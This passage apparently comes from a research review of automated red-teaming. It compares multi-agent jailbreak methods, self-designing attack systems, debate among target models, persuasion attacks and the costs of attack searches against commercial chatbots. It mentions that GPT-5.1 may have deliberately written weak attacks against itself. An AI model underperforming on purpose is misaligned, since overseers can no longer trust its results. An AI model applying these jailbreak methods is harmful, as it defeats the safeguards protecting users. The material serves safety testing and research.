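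The target is a weak proposer partly because it often refuses. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack against itself. But GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent software refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think it may have deliberately written weak attacks, but acknowledge that the results don't establish a motive.

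In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, using the target as critic with a separate proposer again had the highest success rate in all four settings. But in three of them, a target that did both jobs now beat the two separate sessions, so the full ranking of the three arrangements did not carry over, as the paper concludes it did. The description "poor proposer" may therefore fit GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5.5.

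The advantage also varies with the kind of failure. One category of telecom tasks, refunds that break company policy, has about 20 tasks for each type of attack. In this category, the target was the better critic for two of the three agents in direct attacks, but the worse critic for all three in indirect attacks, where the success rate for one agent fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The published breakdown for office workflow tasks repeats the telecom figures for direct attacks row by row, so the category results contain at least one error.

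All three arrangements use one criticism and one new proposal per failed attempt, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in *X-Teaming*. But Kang and colleagues don't report how many attempts each task allowed, and no version used the critic's calls for further attempts instead. The experiment is good evidence about who should criticise, but it doesn't show whether criticism is worth the extra calls. It also omits the fourth combination, a separate critic with the target as proposer.

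### Do attackers debate before they act?

In most published systems, the agents divide the work or criticise one another, and the evidence on debate between attackers comes mainly from one small experiment. In *HarmTransform*, Zhu (2025) had several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discuss how to reword a harmful request, in order to produce training data that would help models recognise such requests. Three debaters, each with a different character, first state their ideas separately, then read one another's statements and respond once. A further model call summarises what they agree on, and a last one writes the new request.

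Zhu tested this on 100 requests and counted a success if the new version of the request kept the original aim and the target didn't refuse it. That is a lower standard than requiring a harmful answer, since a reply can be useless without being a refusal.

| Method | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Three debaters, one round of replies | 36 |
| One model, one call | 24 |
| Three separate statements, no replies | 22 |
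| One model that criticises its own draft | 18 |

The debate produced 14 more successes than the separate statements alone. Adding more debaters didn't clearly help, and more rounds tended to make the results worse. Zhu suggests that long discussions were too repetitive for the summary to capture the useful points.

A second comparison casts doubt on even the gain from one round. Zhu compared versions of 50 requests written before and after the debaters replied to one another. The replies turned eight failures into successes and six successes into failures, a net gain of two requests, or four percentage points. In the cases that got worse, the debaters often added too much detail or made the request's purpose more obvious.

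The debate takes eight model calls per request (three opening statements, three replies, a summary and the final text), while the single model had one. By the formula for repeated sampling, two independent tries by that model would succeed on at most 42% of requests, and the second try would take another query to the target. Zhu didn't test a single model with more calls, so we don't know whether the debate beats repeated tries by one model.

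*Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method as a debate, but the two sides are an attacker and a defender. The attacker proposes a strategy, the defender identifies its weaknesses and suggests a defence, and the attacker revises the strategy in response. This is closer to criticism, because the attacker has no rival proposals to choose between. In Asad and colleagues' RedDebate, the models under test are the debaters.

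### Letting a model design the system

People chose the roles in all these systems, but *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to GPT-5, which writes the code for a complete red-teaming system. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 produces three designs, and AgenticRed tests each on 16 HarmBench goals. It then tests the best design on 50 goals and adds it to an archive with its score. GPT-5 reads the archive before it writes the next designs.

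The best designs succeeded on 96% of goals against Llama 2-7B, 98% against Llama 3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The highest rates among the earlier methods in the comparison were 60%, 88% and 83%. Five people checked a sample of the results, and a majority rejected 13 of the 151 successes that the judge had counted.

Yuan and colleagues then used two of the designs, unchanged, against commercial models. RAID-BEAM is a beam search that GPT-5 developed against Llama 2-7B. CEGIS-CSR, developed against Qwen3-8B, tries to repair failed attempts. The figures for X-Teaming come from another paper.

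| Target | RAID-BEAM | Queries per success | CEGIS-CSR | Queries per success | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 | 70% | 52 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 | 44% | 85 | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 | 44% | 53 | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 957 | 54% | 55 | 67.9% |

RAID-BEAM's high success rates took many queries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its success rate was four percentage points higher than CEGIS-CSR's, but it used about 14 times as many queries per success. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it averaged 957 queries and still did worse than X-Teaming, which could send at most 500 per goal. The design stage takes even more queries, and no single attacker had a comparable budget. Each generation runs 3 × 16 + 50 = 98 attempts at a goal, or about 980 over ten generations, and each attempt can take many queries.

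GPT-5 also depended heavily on human work. The archive began with two human-written designs, and when the researchers removed the stronger one, the results stopped improving after the second generation. The designs were also similar, because all ten generations against Llama 2-7B used attack templates and recombined successful prompts.

In an early trial, Yuan and colleagues filled the archive with general problem-solving designs, including a debate between models. The debate succeeded on none of the goals against Llama 2-7B. But none of the designs received the target's replies, and even the best had a success rate of only 6%, so the lack of feedback probably explains the debate's failure better than the debate format does.

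### One attacker that learns from past runs

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a single attacker instead of adding more. The attacker, GPT-4o mini, can use seven tools that rewrite a request, six of them from earlier work, and follows a written guide to choosing among them. A stronger model revises the guide after reading records of practice runs. The program accepts a revision only if it raises the score on a separate set of cases.

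The table gives results for two targets that work through the coding tool Claude Code. Agent Security Bench measures how often the target carries out the harmful task, while AgentHarm gives an average score for how much of the task the target completes. The attacker was limited to 20 steps, with or without a guide.

| Benchmark | Target | Original request, one query | No guide | Human-written guide | Learned guide |
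|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| AgentHarm | MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| AgentHarm | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7% | 34.3% | 40.5% | 74.3% |

The learned guide did best in every row. It also reduced tool calls, from 3.0 to 1.8 per case in the first row, so a larger budget during the test cannot explain the gain. On Agent Security Bench, however, the targets usually carried out the original request even without an attack. On AgentHarm, the attacker without a guide did worse against DeepSeek than one plain request did, so an adaptive attacker can make a request less effective by rewriting it.

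In the first row, the published learning stage adds 1,000 practice and validation runs, 560 of which test each of the seven tools on 80 cases. Those tests seem to provide most of the benefit. Without them, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as with no guide at all. When the guide drew on the tool tests but not on the records of full attacks, the rate was 85.0%.

Learning can also fit the guide too closely to a few examples. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, the last accepted revision raised the score from 18.5% to 28.1% on the 20 validation cases but lowered it from 28.8% to 20.8% on the test cases.

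### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Two studies outside red-teaming compared a team of agents with a single agent on nearly equal budgets and reached opposite results. One of them, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), used customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Its team had a coordinator, an agent for the database and an adviser on company policy. The team and the single agent had the same limit on the text they could generate. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, and it ran out of budget or failed to act more often than the single agent.

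*AgentRadio* (2026) describes a team of four agents that stay aware of one another's work during long tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the team completed 62.1% of the tasks at a cost of $19.45 per task. Running a single agent six times independently and keeping the best run completed 37.9% at $17.76 per task. With a cheaper DeepSeek model, the team led by 19.4 percentage points, again at about the same cost as the single-agent runs.

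A red-teaming study could make the same comparison by adding up what the planner, critic and judge cost per goal and spending that amount on more attempts by one attacker. The *AgentRadio* result suggests that a team could still do better, but Yang and Shi detected no advantage for the team on tasks that are closer to the shop's.

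## Does debate between models bring out failures that single answers hide?

In HarmTransform, attackers debate before the target receives anything. In RedDebate, the targets themselves debate a risky prompt, and a separate judge checks their answers. A model that refuses when asked alone might comply after reading another model's persuasive answer. A model that first answers unsafely might also withdraw its answer after reading a refusal.

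Asad and colleagues designed RedDebate so that debate would expose unsafe answers and teach the models to stop giving them.

### How RedDebate runs a debate

RedDebate doesn't write any attacks. It takes its prompts from fixed lists, mainly HarmBench and CoSafe, a set of conversations in which the risky request is indirect. In the standard version, three models debate each prompt for three rounds:

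1. Each model answers the prompt without seeing the other answers.
2. The program adds the answers to a shared record. In the next two rounds, each model reads this record, comments on the other answers if it wants to, and revises its own.
3. After the last round, Llama Guard labels all nine answers as safe or unsafe.
4. If at least one answer was unsafe, GPT-4o mini reads the whole debate and writes advice on how to avoid the mistake. The program can store this advice for later debates.

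The main measure is the error rate, the share of all answers that the judge labels unsafe. With P prompts, N models and T rounds, it is

error rate = number of unsafe answers / (P × N × T).

Suppose three chatbots, all with the shop's 30-day rule, debate the message from the customer who bought a kettle 45 days ago.

| Round | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Promises a refund because the kettle arrived late |
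| 2 | Accepts C's argument and promises a refund | Points out that the 30 days start at purchase | Repeats its promise |
| 3 | Withdraws its promise | Refuses | Withdraws its promise |

Three of the nine answers break the rule, so the error rate is 33%, the same as in the first round alone. A tester who looked only at the error rate would miss that the debate made chatbot A fail on a message it had refused, and then corrected both A and C.

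### Peers, a devil and an angel, or a questioner

In the simplest format, the three models are peers with identical instructions. Asad and colleagues noticed that peers often gave similar answers and rarely criticised each other unless something prompted them to, so they tried two other formats.

The devil-and-angel format tests only one model. After each answer, a helper model called the devil argues against it and another called the angel supports it. The devil has to disagree with every answer, so it would object whether a chatbot promised the refund or correctly refused it.

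In the Socratic format, a questioner joins the three peers. After every round except the last, it asks about an assumption, a gap in the reasoning or a possible risk. For example, it might ask the chatbots whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery. The judge ignores what the questioner, the devil and the angel write, and labels only the answers of the models under test.

### Debate made most models safer

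The first trio consisted of small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 mini. The table gives their error rates on HarmBench.

| Format | All three | Mistral | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 38.7% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Peers | 28.8% | 37.2% | 21.3% | 27.9% |
| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.3% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Socratic | 21.0% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 21.6% |

The rates for debate include the first round, when the models have nothing to react to. If about 38.7% of first-round answers were unsafe in the Socratic format too, the average rate in the other two rounds must have been about 12%.

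Debate also helped stronger models. When three leading models of 2025 debated as peers, Grok-4's error rate fell from 5.5% in the first round to 0.5% in the third, the full-size DeepSeek R1's fell from 28.3% to 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 9.0% to 1.3%.

The questioner was GPT-4o mini, a more capable model than the small debaters, so the improvement might have come from its guidance. Asad and colleagues checked this by using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the questioner, with a second trio of debaters. Over three rounds, the error rate fell from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. For R1-8B, a small version of DeepSeek R1, it fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. A weak questioner can evidently be enough to reduce errors greatly in some models. But the questioner's instructions include an example question about misuse, so it still steers the debate towards safety.

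A model can also improve its answers without debate. When each model in the first trio criticised its own answer against a written rule and then revised it, the error rate on HarmBench was 15.4%, lower than in any of the three debate formats. On CoSafe, the error rate with self-criticism was 8.1%, compared with 4.5% for the Socratic format and 7.4% for single answers.

### Safe answers that become unsafe

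Although the overall error rate fell, Llama and Phi sometimes gave a safe answer first, often a one-line refusal, and an unsafe one later. In one published example, one model refuses while the other two give unsafe answers. In the second round, the model that refused joins in by offering an alternative method. Asad and colleagues attribute this to pressure to take part.

The devil-and-angel format caused the most of these changes. The Socratic format caused the fewest, but those changes took fewer rounds on average. The difference is less than one round, because there are only three rounds and a change can happen only in the second or third.

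The devil's instructions probably explain the first result. The devil objects to every answer, so a model that refuses is given an argument for answering, but in a peer debate the other models may all have refused too. The same objections lead some models to withdraw unsafe answers, which may be why this format also lowered the overall error rate.

The debaters' instructions could also contribute. They call for a thorough answer and discourage very short ones, so a model that only writes "I can't help with that" is not following them. GPT-OSS-20B, however, kept refusing in a few words when it debated HarmBench prompts with Grok-3-mini and R1-8B. Its error rate was 1.3% when it answered alone and between 0.9% and 1.4% in the three debate formats, so it did not become unsafe, but it also did little to correct the other two models.

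A little arithmetic shows how debate can reduce unsafe answers and expose new ones at the same time. Let u be the share of answers that are unsafe in one round, r the share of those that the model corrects in the next, and c the share of safe answers that turn unsafe. The unsafe share in the next round is then

u × (1 − r) + (1 − u) × c.

If u is 20%, r is 50% and c is 5%, then 14% of answers in the next round are unsafe, made up of 10% that stayed unsafe and 4% that were previously safe. The share of unsafe answers has fallen by six percentage points, but the share of prompts on which the model has failed at least once has risen from 20% to 24%.

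With these values of r and c, debate makes a model safer only if u is above c / (r + c), or about 9%. Debate could make a model that rarely fails worse, because it has few mistakes to correct and many safe answers that could turn unsafe. The leading models started with low failure rates and still improved, which suggests that few of their safe answers turned unsafe. For a version of Llama 3.2-3B that had not been trained to follow instructions, the error rate rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, and was still 38.8% in the third. This model mostly ignored what the others wrote.

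Some apparent changes may also be mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard. Asad and colleagues labelled 315 debate answers themselves, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 87%. They report a precision of 90% (the share of the judge's positive labels that were right) and a recall of 94% (the share of truly positive answers that it labelled positive). These three figures are consistent only if about 250 of the 315 answers were positive. Since most answers in the debates were safe, "positive" probably means safe here. The judge would then have wrongly flagged about 15 of 250 safe answers and missed about 26 of 65 unsafe ones.

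At that rate, each safe answer has a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged as unsafe. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a model that stays safe in both later rounds has a 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12% chance of appearing to turn unsafe. A failure that the judge misses in the first round can also look new if the judge catches it in a later one. A tester should therefore read the conversations in which an answer seems to change before concluding that debate caused a failure.

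### Does debate reveal more than asking again?

A model may give an unsafe answer in the third round of a debate simply because it has had three chances to give one. To show that debate brings out hidden failures, a tester has to compare it with asking the same model three times separately.

Asad and colleagues collected independent answers, but they used them to compare the safety of the methods. The table compares the Socratic format with three independent answers per prompt from each model in the second trio.

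| Model | Unsafe answers in the debate | Unsafe answers when sampled independently | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer in three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 24.8% | 44.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| R1-8B | 33.4% | 47.3% | 63.5% |
| Average | 28.9% | 42.8% | 53.1% |

Debate gave safer answers, but the last column matters more to someone looking for failures. Without debate, each model failed at least once on an average of 53.1% of the prompts. R1-8B failed at least once on 63.5%, so the trio's nine independent answers must have included a failure on at least that many.

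One independent answer is unsafe 42.8% of the time on average, and two more tries raise the share of prompts with a failure to 53.1%. The extra tries therefore produce a failure on about 18% of the prompts that a model answered safely the first time (10.3 out of 57.2 percentage points). To reveal more failures than asking twice more does, debate would need to turn more than about 18% of safe first answers unsafe.

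The paper doesn't report the share of prompts on which a model failed at least once during a debate, but the rates for each round limit it. In the test with the small Llama questioner, Gemma's rates were 34.2%, 12.9% and 9.4%, so the share could be at most 56.5%, and only if no prompt caused more than one failure. To match the 53.5% from repeated sampling, at least 19.3% of the prompts would have to cause their first failure in the later rounds. The rates for those rounds total only 22.3%, so nearly all of their unsafe answers would have to be on prompts that hadn't already caused a failure. That is unlikely, since a model that has just given an unsafe answer will sometimes repeat it.

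The same reasoning applies to the leading models. After the first round, Grok-4's error rates were 1.5% and 0.5%, so debate could have exposed new failures on at most 2% of the prompts. The limit is 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.4% for DeepSeek R1. No repeated samples from these models are available for comparison.

The program produced 68 pieces of advice from a random sample of 120 HarmBench debates among the first trio, according to an appendix. It writes advice only after an unsafe answer, so at least one model seems to have failed in about 57% of the debates. Mistral alone gave unsafe answers to 58.5% of the prompts when it answered each one once. The sample has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the paper doesn't specify which debate format it came from. Even so, the figures don't suggest that nine answers in a debate expose failures on more prompts than one answer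 from the weakest model.

Repeated sampling also has limits. Increasing the number of independent answers from three to five raised the average share of prompts with a failure only from 53.1% to 53.6%, and five answers used more tokens per model than the Socratic debate did. But R1-8B's results for three and five answers are identical on all three published measures, which may be a copying error. The share rose by just under one percentage point for both Gemma and Qwen.

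Debate could still be useful if it finds different failures. A tester could give each model the same prompt nine times separately, then look for prompts that it always refused alone but complied with in a debate. Such prompts would be stronger evidence of a hidden weakness than a higher total number of failures. For the shop, they might show that its chatbot never promises the refund when a customer asks for it, but does after reading that another chatbot has approved it.

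Whether that matters depends on how the shop uses the chatbot. If several chatbots discuss each case before replying, the debate tests the system the shop actually uses. If customers talk to a single chatbot, its failure in a debate suggests only that it might also give in to a customer who claims a colleague has already agreed.

### Learning from failures and stopping early

RedDebate can use the advice from earlier debates in several ways. The simplest is to store it as text and show each model the five most relevant pieces when a new prompt arrives. RedDebate can also train the models on the advice, updating them after every ten new pieces, or turn the advice into rules that block similar requests before they reach a model.

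In the Socratic format, these memories lowered the first trio's error rate on HarmBench from 21.0% to 15.2% with text, 14.1% with training and 6.1% with both. Blocking rules lowered it to 3.6%. Asad and colleagues made the rules from 120 debates on the same benchmark, a number they chose because it worked better than 80 or 200. Some of the gain may come from recognising familiar requests. The result for Phi also excludes the quarter of its responses that ended in a technical error.

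The advice helped on new prompts. When Qwen had the text memory from HarmBench, its error rate on a different list of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak, fell from 41.5% to 6.5%. But combining text with training made some models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a list of safe questions that look risky, Mistral answered 73.6% without any memory and 59.6% with both text and training. For Phi, the share fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while for Llama it rose slightly. With text alone, the share changed by no more than one percentage point for any of the three models.

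A tester who wants to find failures should leave the memory off at first. With it on, the models learn from each debate and become less likely to fail on the next prompt, so the number of failures depends on the order of the prompts. The memory is more useful later, for checking whether a fix works.

Debate takes more computing than a single answer. The Socratic questioner adds about 10.6% more tokens and 6.3% more running time. But each turn of debate took less time than a round of self-criticism, which needs three calls in a row to answer, criticise and revise. For Qwen, a debate turn averaged 21.6 seconds and a round of self-criticism averaged 28.2 seconds, even though self-criticism produced fewer tokens.

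Asad and colleagues tried to reduce the number of calls by ending a debate as soon as all three models gave safe answers in the same round. On 400 HarmBench prompts, this removed 1,686 of the 3,600 answers, which they reported as a 46% reduction. When they rebuilt the text memory from the shorter debates, the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8% because the shorter debates left out some failures that appeared only in later rounds.

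For a tester, this rule stops debates at the wrong point, because only a debate with no unsafe answers so far can still expose a prompt's first failure. It would make more sense to stop a debate after an unsafe answer and continue the rest, which would also save calls. Ending a debate after the first round removes six answers and ending it after the second removes three, so the total of 1,686 answers removed means that at most 281 debates had a fully safe first round. The other 119 or more had already produced a failure, and stopping them after that round would have saved at least 714 answers.

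### Debating with a harmful model

In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) instructed each model to be harmless, neutral or harmful, whereas no model in RedDebate is told to give unsafe answers. Two models answered each of 100 opening messages from the crowdworker attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's.

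A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how likely they were to be offensive. The table shows the average score before and after the two rounds of revision.

| First model | Before | After | Second model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, harmless | 0.279 | 0.358 | Uncensored Llama 2, harmful | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Uncensored Llama 2, harmless | 0.352 | 0.406 | Uncensored Llama 2, harmful | 0.621 | 0.435 |
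| Uncensored Llama 2, harmful | 0.619 | 0.519 | Uncensored Llama 2, harmful | 0.619 | 0.532 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless | 0.199 | 0.171 | Text-curie-001, harmful | 0.782 | 0.577 |
| Text-davinci-003, neutral | 0.198 | 0.671 | Text-davinci-003, harmful | 0.672 | 0.826 |

In the first two pairs, the harmful model improved more than the harmless one worsened. After the debate, the harmful Llama model also scored lower than the 0.527 it reached by reviewing its own answers alone. Debate can therefore help a developer who must use a compromised model. But a developer who also had the harmless model could use its first answer, which scored lower than either model's answer after the debate.

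The last pair shows a much larger change for the worse. A neutral copy of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, began at 0.198 and ended at 0.671 after debating a harmful copy, which also got worse. By contrast, Chern and colleagues report that two harmful Llama models both improved, and suggest that the uncensored model may have kept some of its safety training.

Offensiveness is an imperfect measure of danger. A polite answer with dangerous instructions might get a low score, and even the harmless Llama model, which refused most requests, started at 0.279. The scores are better for comparing the same model before and after a debate than for judging whether it is safe.

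### Debating with a persuasive opponent

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could talk others into wrong answers. Three models debated questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds. The researchers instructed one of the three to defend a wrong answer throughout. The group's answer was the one most of the models gave at the end.

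This opponent lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. Some of the loss would happen without any persuasion, because the opponent also has a vote. Suppose each honest model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and there are only two possible answers. A majority of three honest models is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. If one of the three always votes for the wrong answer, both of the others must be right, which happens only 0.8² = 64% of the time.

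Because the opponent has a vote from the start, the change during the debate is better evidence of persuasion. With GPT-3.5, the group's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, depending on the subject. On the questions about misconceptions, the share of other models that agreed with the opponent rose by 40 points. GPT-4o was much harder to persuade. The group's accuracy fell by about six points on two of the subjects and rose on the other two, and agreement with the opponent fell on all four.

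Adding models or rounds did little to protect the group. Amayuelas and colleagues also let the opponent prepare several arguments and use the one a separate model ranked most convincing. On the misconception questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by five points during the debate, but it had risen by almost three with ordinary arguments. These tests measure mistakes on exam-style questions, so they don't show that the same arguments would make a model do something dangerous.

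*Amplified Vulnerabilities* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that four debate systems built on commercial models produced more harmful content than single models did, even when the researchers sent the original requests unchanged. This seems to contradict RedDebate, but the two projects used different models, roles and measures. Qi and colleagues' systems assign roles such as critic, scientist or problem-solver, which may encourage detailed answers, whereas RedDebate's questioner looks for risks. Commercial models may also refuse more often at the start, leaving fewer unsafe answers for debate to correct.

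### Why models agree on a wrong answer

Models can agree because they all started with the same mistake. Three copies of the shop's chatbot, for example, would all misread an unclear refund policy in the same way. RedDebate has a separate judge for this reason. Asad and colleagues found that models corrected more unsafe answers when the first answers to a prompt differed more in meaning, and that similar answers more often stayed unchanged.

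Models can also abandon a good answer because of what other models write. Chern and colleagues instructed each neutral model to treat the other's answer as advice and write an updated one. RedDebate likewise instructs debaters to include useful ideas from others. A model that follows such instructions may adopt part of an answer without checking it. The neutral copy of text-davinci-003 debated another copy of itself that had harmful instructions, and its score moved most of the way towards that copy's starting score, even though its partner was not a stronger model.

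Persuasion has a similar effect when a model can't tell a sound argument from a confident one. Chatbot C might argue that a late delivery justifies a refund. If chatbot A doesn't know that the refund period starts on the date of purchase, the argument looks reasonable, and a third round lets C repeat it.

Agreement after a debate is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate answers. Suppose each of three chatbots breaks a refund rule 20% of the time. All three will break it together in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases if they answer independently, but in 20% if two of them copy the first. A tester should keep the first-round answers, because they are the only ones the models wrote independently.

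## What does a search cost, and does it beat human testers and repeated sampling at the same cost?

A search is worth running only if it finds more failures than a simpler method would for the same money and time. Papers on red-teaming usually report how many messages the target answered, but a tester also pays for the attacker, the judge and the people who check the results.

### What a tester pays for

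The average cost of testing one goal is roughly

cost = Q × q + A × a + J × j + T/G + R × r.

Q, A and J are the numbers of calls to the target, attacker and judge, and q, a and j are the prices per call. T is the cost of any training or practice before the test, and the tester spreads this cost over G goals. A person reads R replies at a cost of r each.

The price of a call depends on its length, and providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In a conversation, the target rereads all the earlier messages at each turn. Suppose each message to the shop's chatbot has 100 tokens and each reply has 200. Over five turns, the chatbot reads 100 + 400 + 700 + 1,000 + 1,300 = 3,500 tokens. It would read only 500 if the five messages were sent separately, although both tests count as five queries. Debate also increases the number of tokens read, because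 each model reads the others' answers.

Preparing a search method can take far more messages than the test itself. DialTree averaged 2.79 queries per goal in its tests, after a training stage that could send up to 1.7 million messages to a small private model. RedTreez needed more than 42,000 messages to a commercial model to build its tree. That is about 42 messages per goal if the tester later uses the tree on 1,000 goals, or about 420 if there are only 100.

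### One run with prices

Suppose the shop runs a search like TAP, with four new versions of each prompt and a width of ten, and a quarter of the prompts fail the off-topic check. At the first level, the attacker writes 4 prompts and the program sends 3 to the chatbot. At the second, it writes 12 and the program sends 9. At the third, it writes 36, of which 27 pass the check, and the chatbot promises the refund in reply to the 18th. A paper would report this as 30 queries (3 + 9 + 18).

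The table gives the full cost if every model charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The prices and lengths are invented.

| Work | Calls | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes prompts | 52 | 2,000 | 200 | 31.2 cents |
| Judge checks the topic | 52 | 400 | 10 | 4.7 cents |
| Target replies | 30 | 500 | 150 | 7.5 cents |
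| Judge scores the replies | 30 | 600 | 10 | 3.9 cents |
| Total | 164 | – | – | 47.3 cents |

The target accounts for only 16% of the cost of the model calls. The attacker costs the most because it reads long instructions and the history of its branch before writing each prompt. If a person who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to check the successful reply, that adds $1, about twice the cost of all the model calls.

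For the same 47.3 cents, the shop could send one message about 124 times, since each try needs one reply and one score, which together cost 0.38 cents. If a researcher compares the two methods at 30 queries each, repeated sampling gets only about a quarter of the search's budget.

At five seconds per call, 164 calls in a row take nearly 14 minutes. If a program makes the calls within each step at the same time, the run takes one minute, because there are four steps at each of three levels. But the program would then send all 27 prompts at the third level instead of stopping after the 18th, which adds nine queries.

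### What TAP cost, and what it would cost now

Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's cost at less than $3 per goal on each of six commercial models, with GPT-4 as the judge. For their 50 goals, that is less than $150 per model. They ran their open models on a single Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, but a tester can pay to use the attacker, judge and target models over the internet. They note that the program can work through each level of the search tree in parallel, which would reduce the running time.

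The TAP paper's query averages include goals on which the attack failed, so dividing them by the success rate gives the number of queries per success. According to the paper, the averages in the original PAIR paper probably cover only successful goals, which would make PAIR appear to need fewer queries. On GPT-4, TAP needed 28.8/0.90 = 32 queries per success and PAIR needed 39.6/0.60 = 66. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP sent about twice as many queries per goal as PAIR but needed fewer per success (194 versus 229).

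Prices have fallen a long way since those tests. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an OpenAI model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

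At that rate, a run that cost $3 in mid-2024 would have cost less than 2 cents two years later using models of the same ability. The estimate is rough. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

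A tester also can't choose a cheaper target, because the shop has to test the chatbot it uses. But cheaper attackers and judges change the comparison with repeated sampling. If attacker and judge prices in the worked example fell 13-fold and the target's price stayed the same, the search would cost 10.6 cents, with 71% of that going to the target. Human review would still cost a dollar. The price of one search would then pay for about 41 repeated tries instead of 124. As attackers and judges get cheaper, the number of target queries becomes a better measure of cost.

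### Which papers give every method the same budget

Some researchers do control the number of queries. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, rebuilt Crescendo with their own attacker model and allowed both methods at most five requests per conversation. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, compared varied and unvaried messages at 500 tries each. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limited conversations to five turns and adjusted single-message methods to send roughly as many messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn methods under one set of limits.

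| Test | Queries per goal | What the number is | Same query budget for all methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4, Chao and colleagues | 23.7 | Average over successes | No |
| TAP on GPT-4, Mehrotra and colleagues | 28.8 | Average over all goals | No |
| Tempest on GPT-4, Zhou and Arel | 48.2 | Average over successes | No |
| X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues | 70 | Usual maximum | No |
| RAID-BEAM on GPT-5.1, Yuan and colleagues | 94 | Queries per success | No |
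| GOAT, Pavlova and colleagues | 50 | Maximum for ten conversations | Yes |
| Varied and plain messages, Hughes and colleagues | 500 | Number of tries compared | Yes |
| Five-turn attacks, *Not All Turns Matter* | 5 | Maximum | Roughly |
| Five multi-turn methods, Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Maximum in the stricter test | Yes |

The second column mixes averages, maximums and rates per success, so its numbers can't be used to rank the methods. A "yes" in the last column covers only messages to the target, not calls to other models. GOAT doesn't use a separate judge during the conversation and, according to its paper, makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo.

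### Is a conversation just several tries?

A five-turn conversation gives the target five chances to fail, so a multi-turn attack could have a high success rate just because it sends more messages. In that case, a tester could do as well by resending a single message.

The success rates in *AutoAdv* (2025) alone don't show that its multi-turn attack beats repeated sampling. Its attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time over five turns. *AutoAdv* attributes the gain to how the attacker adapts and escalates. But if all goals were equally hard, at least one of five independent single-message attempts would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time. Real goals vary in difficulty, which would lower that prediction, so the conversation may have helped.

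*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single messages with conversations written for the same harmful aims. With one attempt at each, the conversations expose more failures, but one attempt at a six-turn conversation sends six messages instead of one. The paper also groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that the conversations had already worked on some model before the comparison.

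Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how much success depends on the budget. They ran each method on 159 HarmBench goals under two sets of limits. In the generous test, each method used its original settings and had up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the strict test, it had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not start again after a failure. The table shows the success rate in the generous test, then in the strict test.

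| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% → 79.3% | 92.5% → 80.5% | 64.8% → 30.8% | 86.8% → 79.3% | 87.9% → 71.7% |
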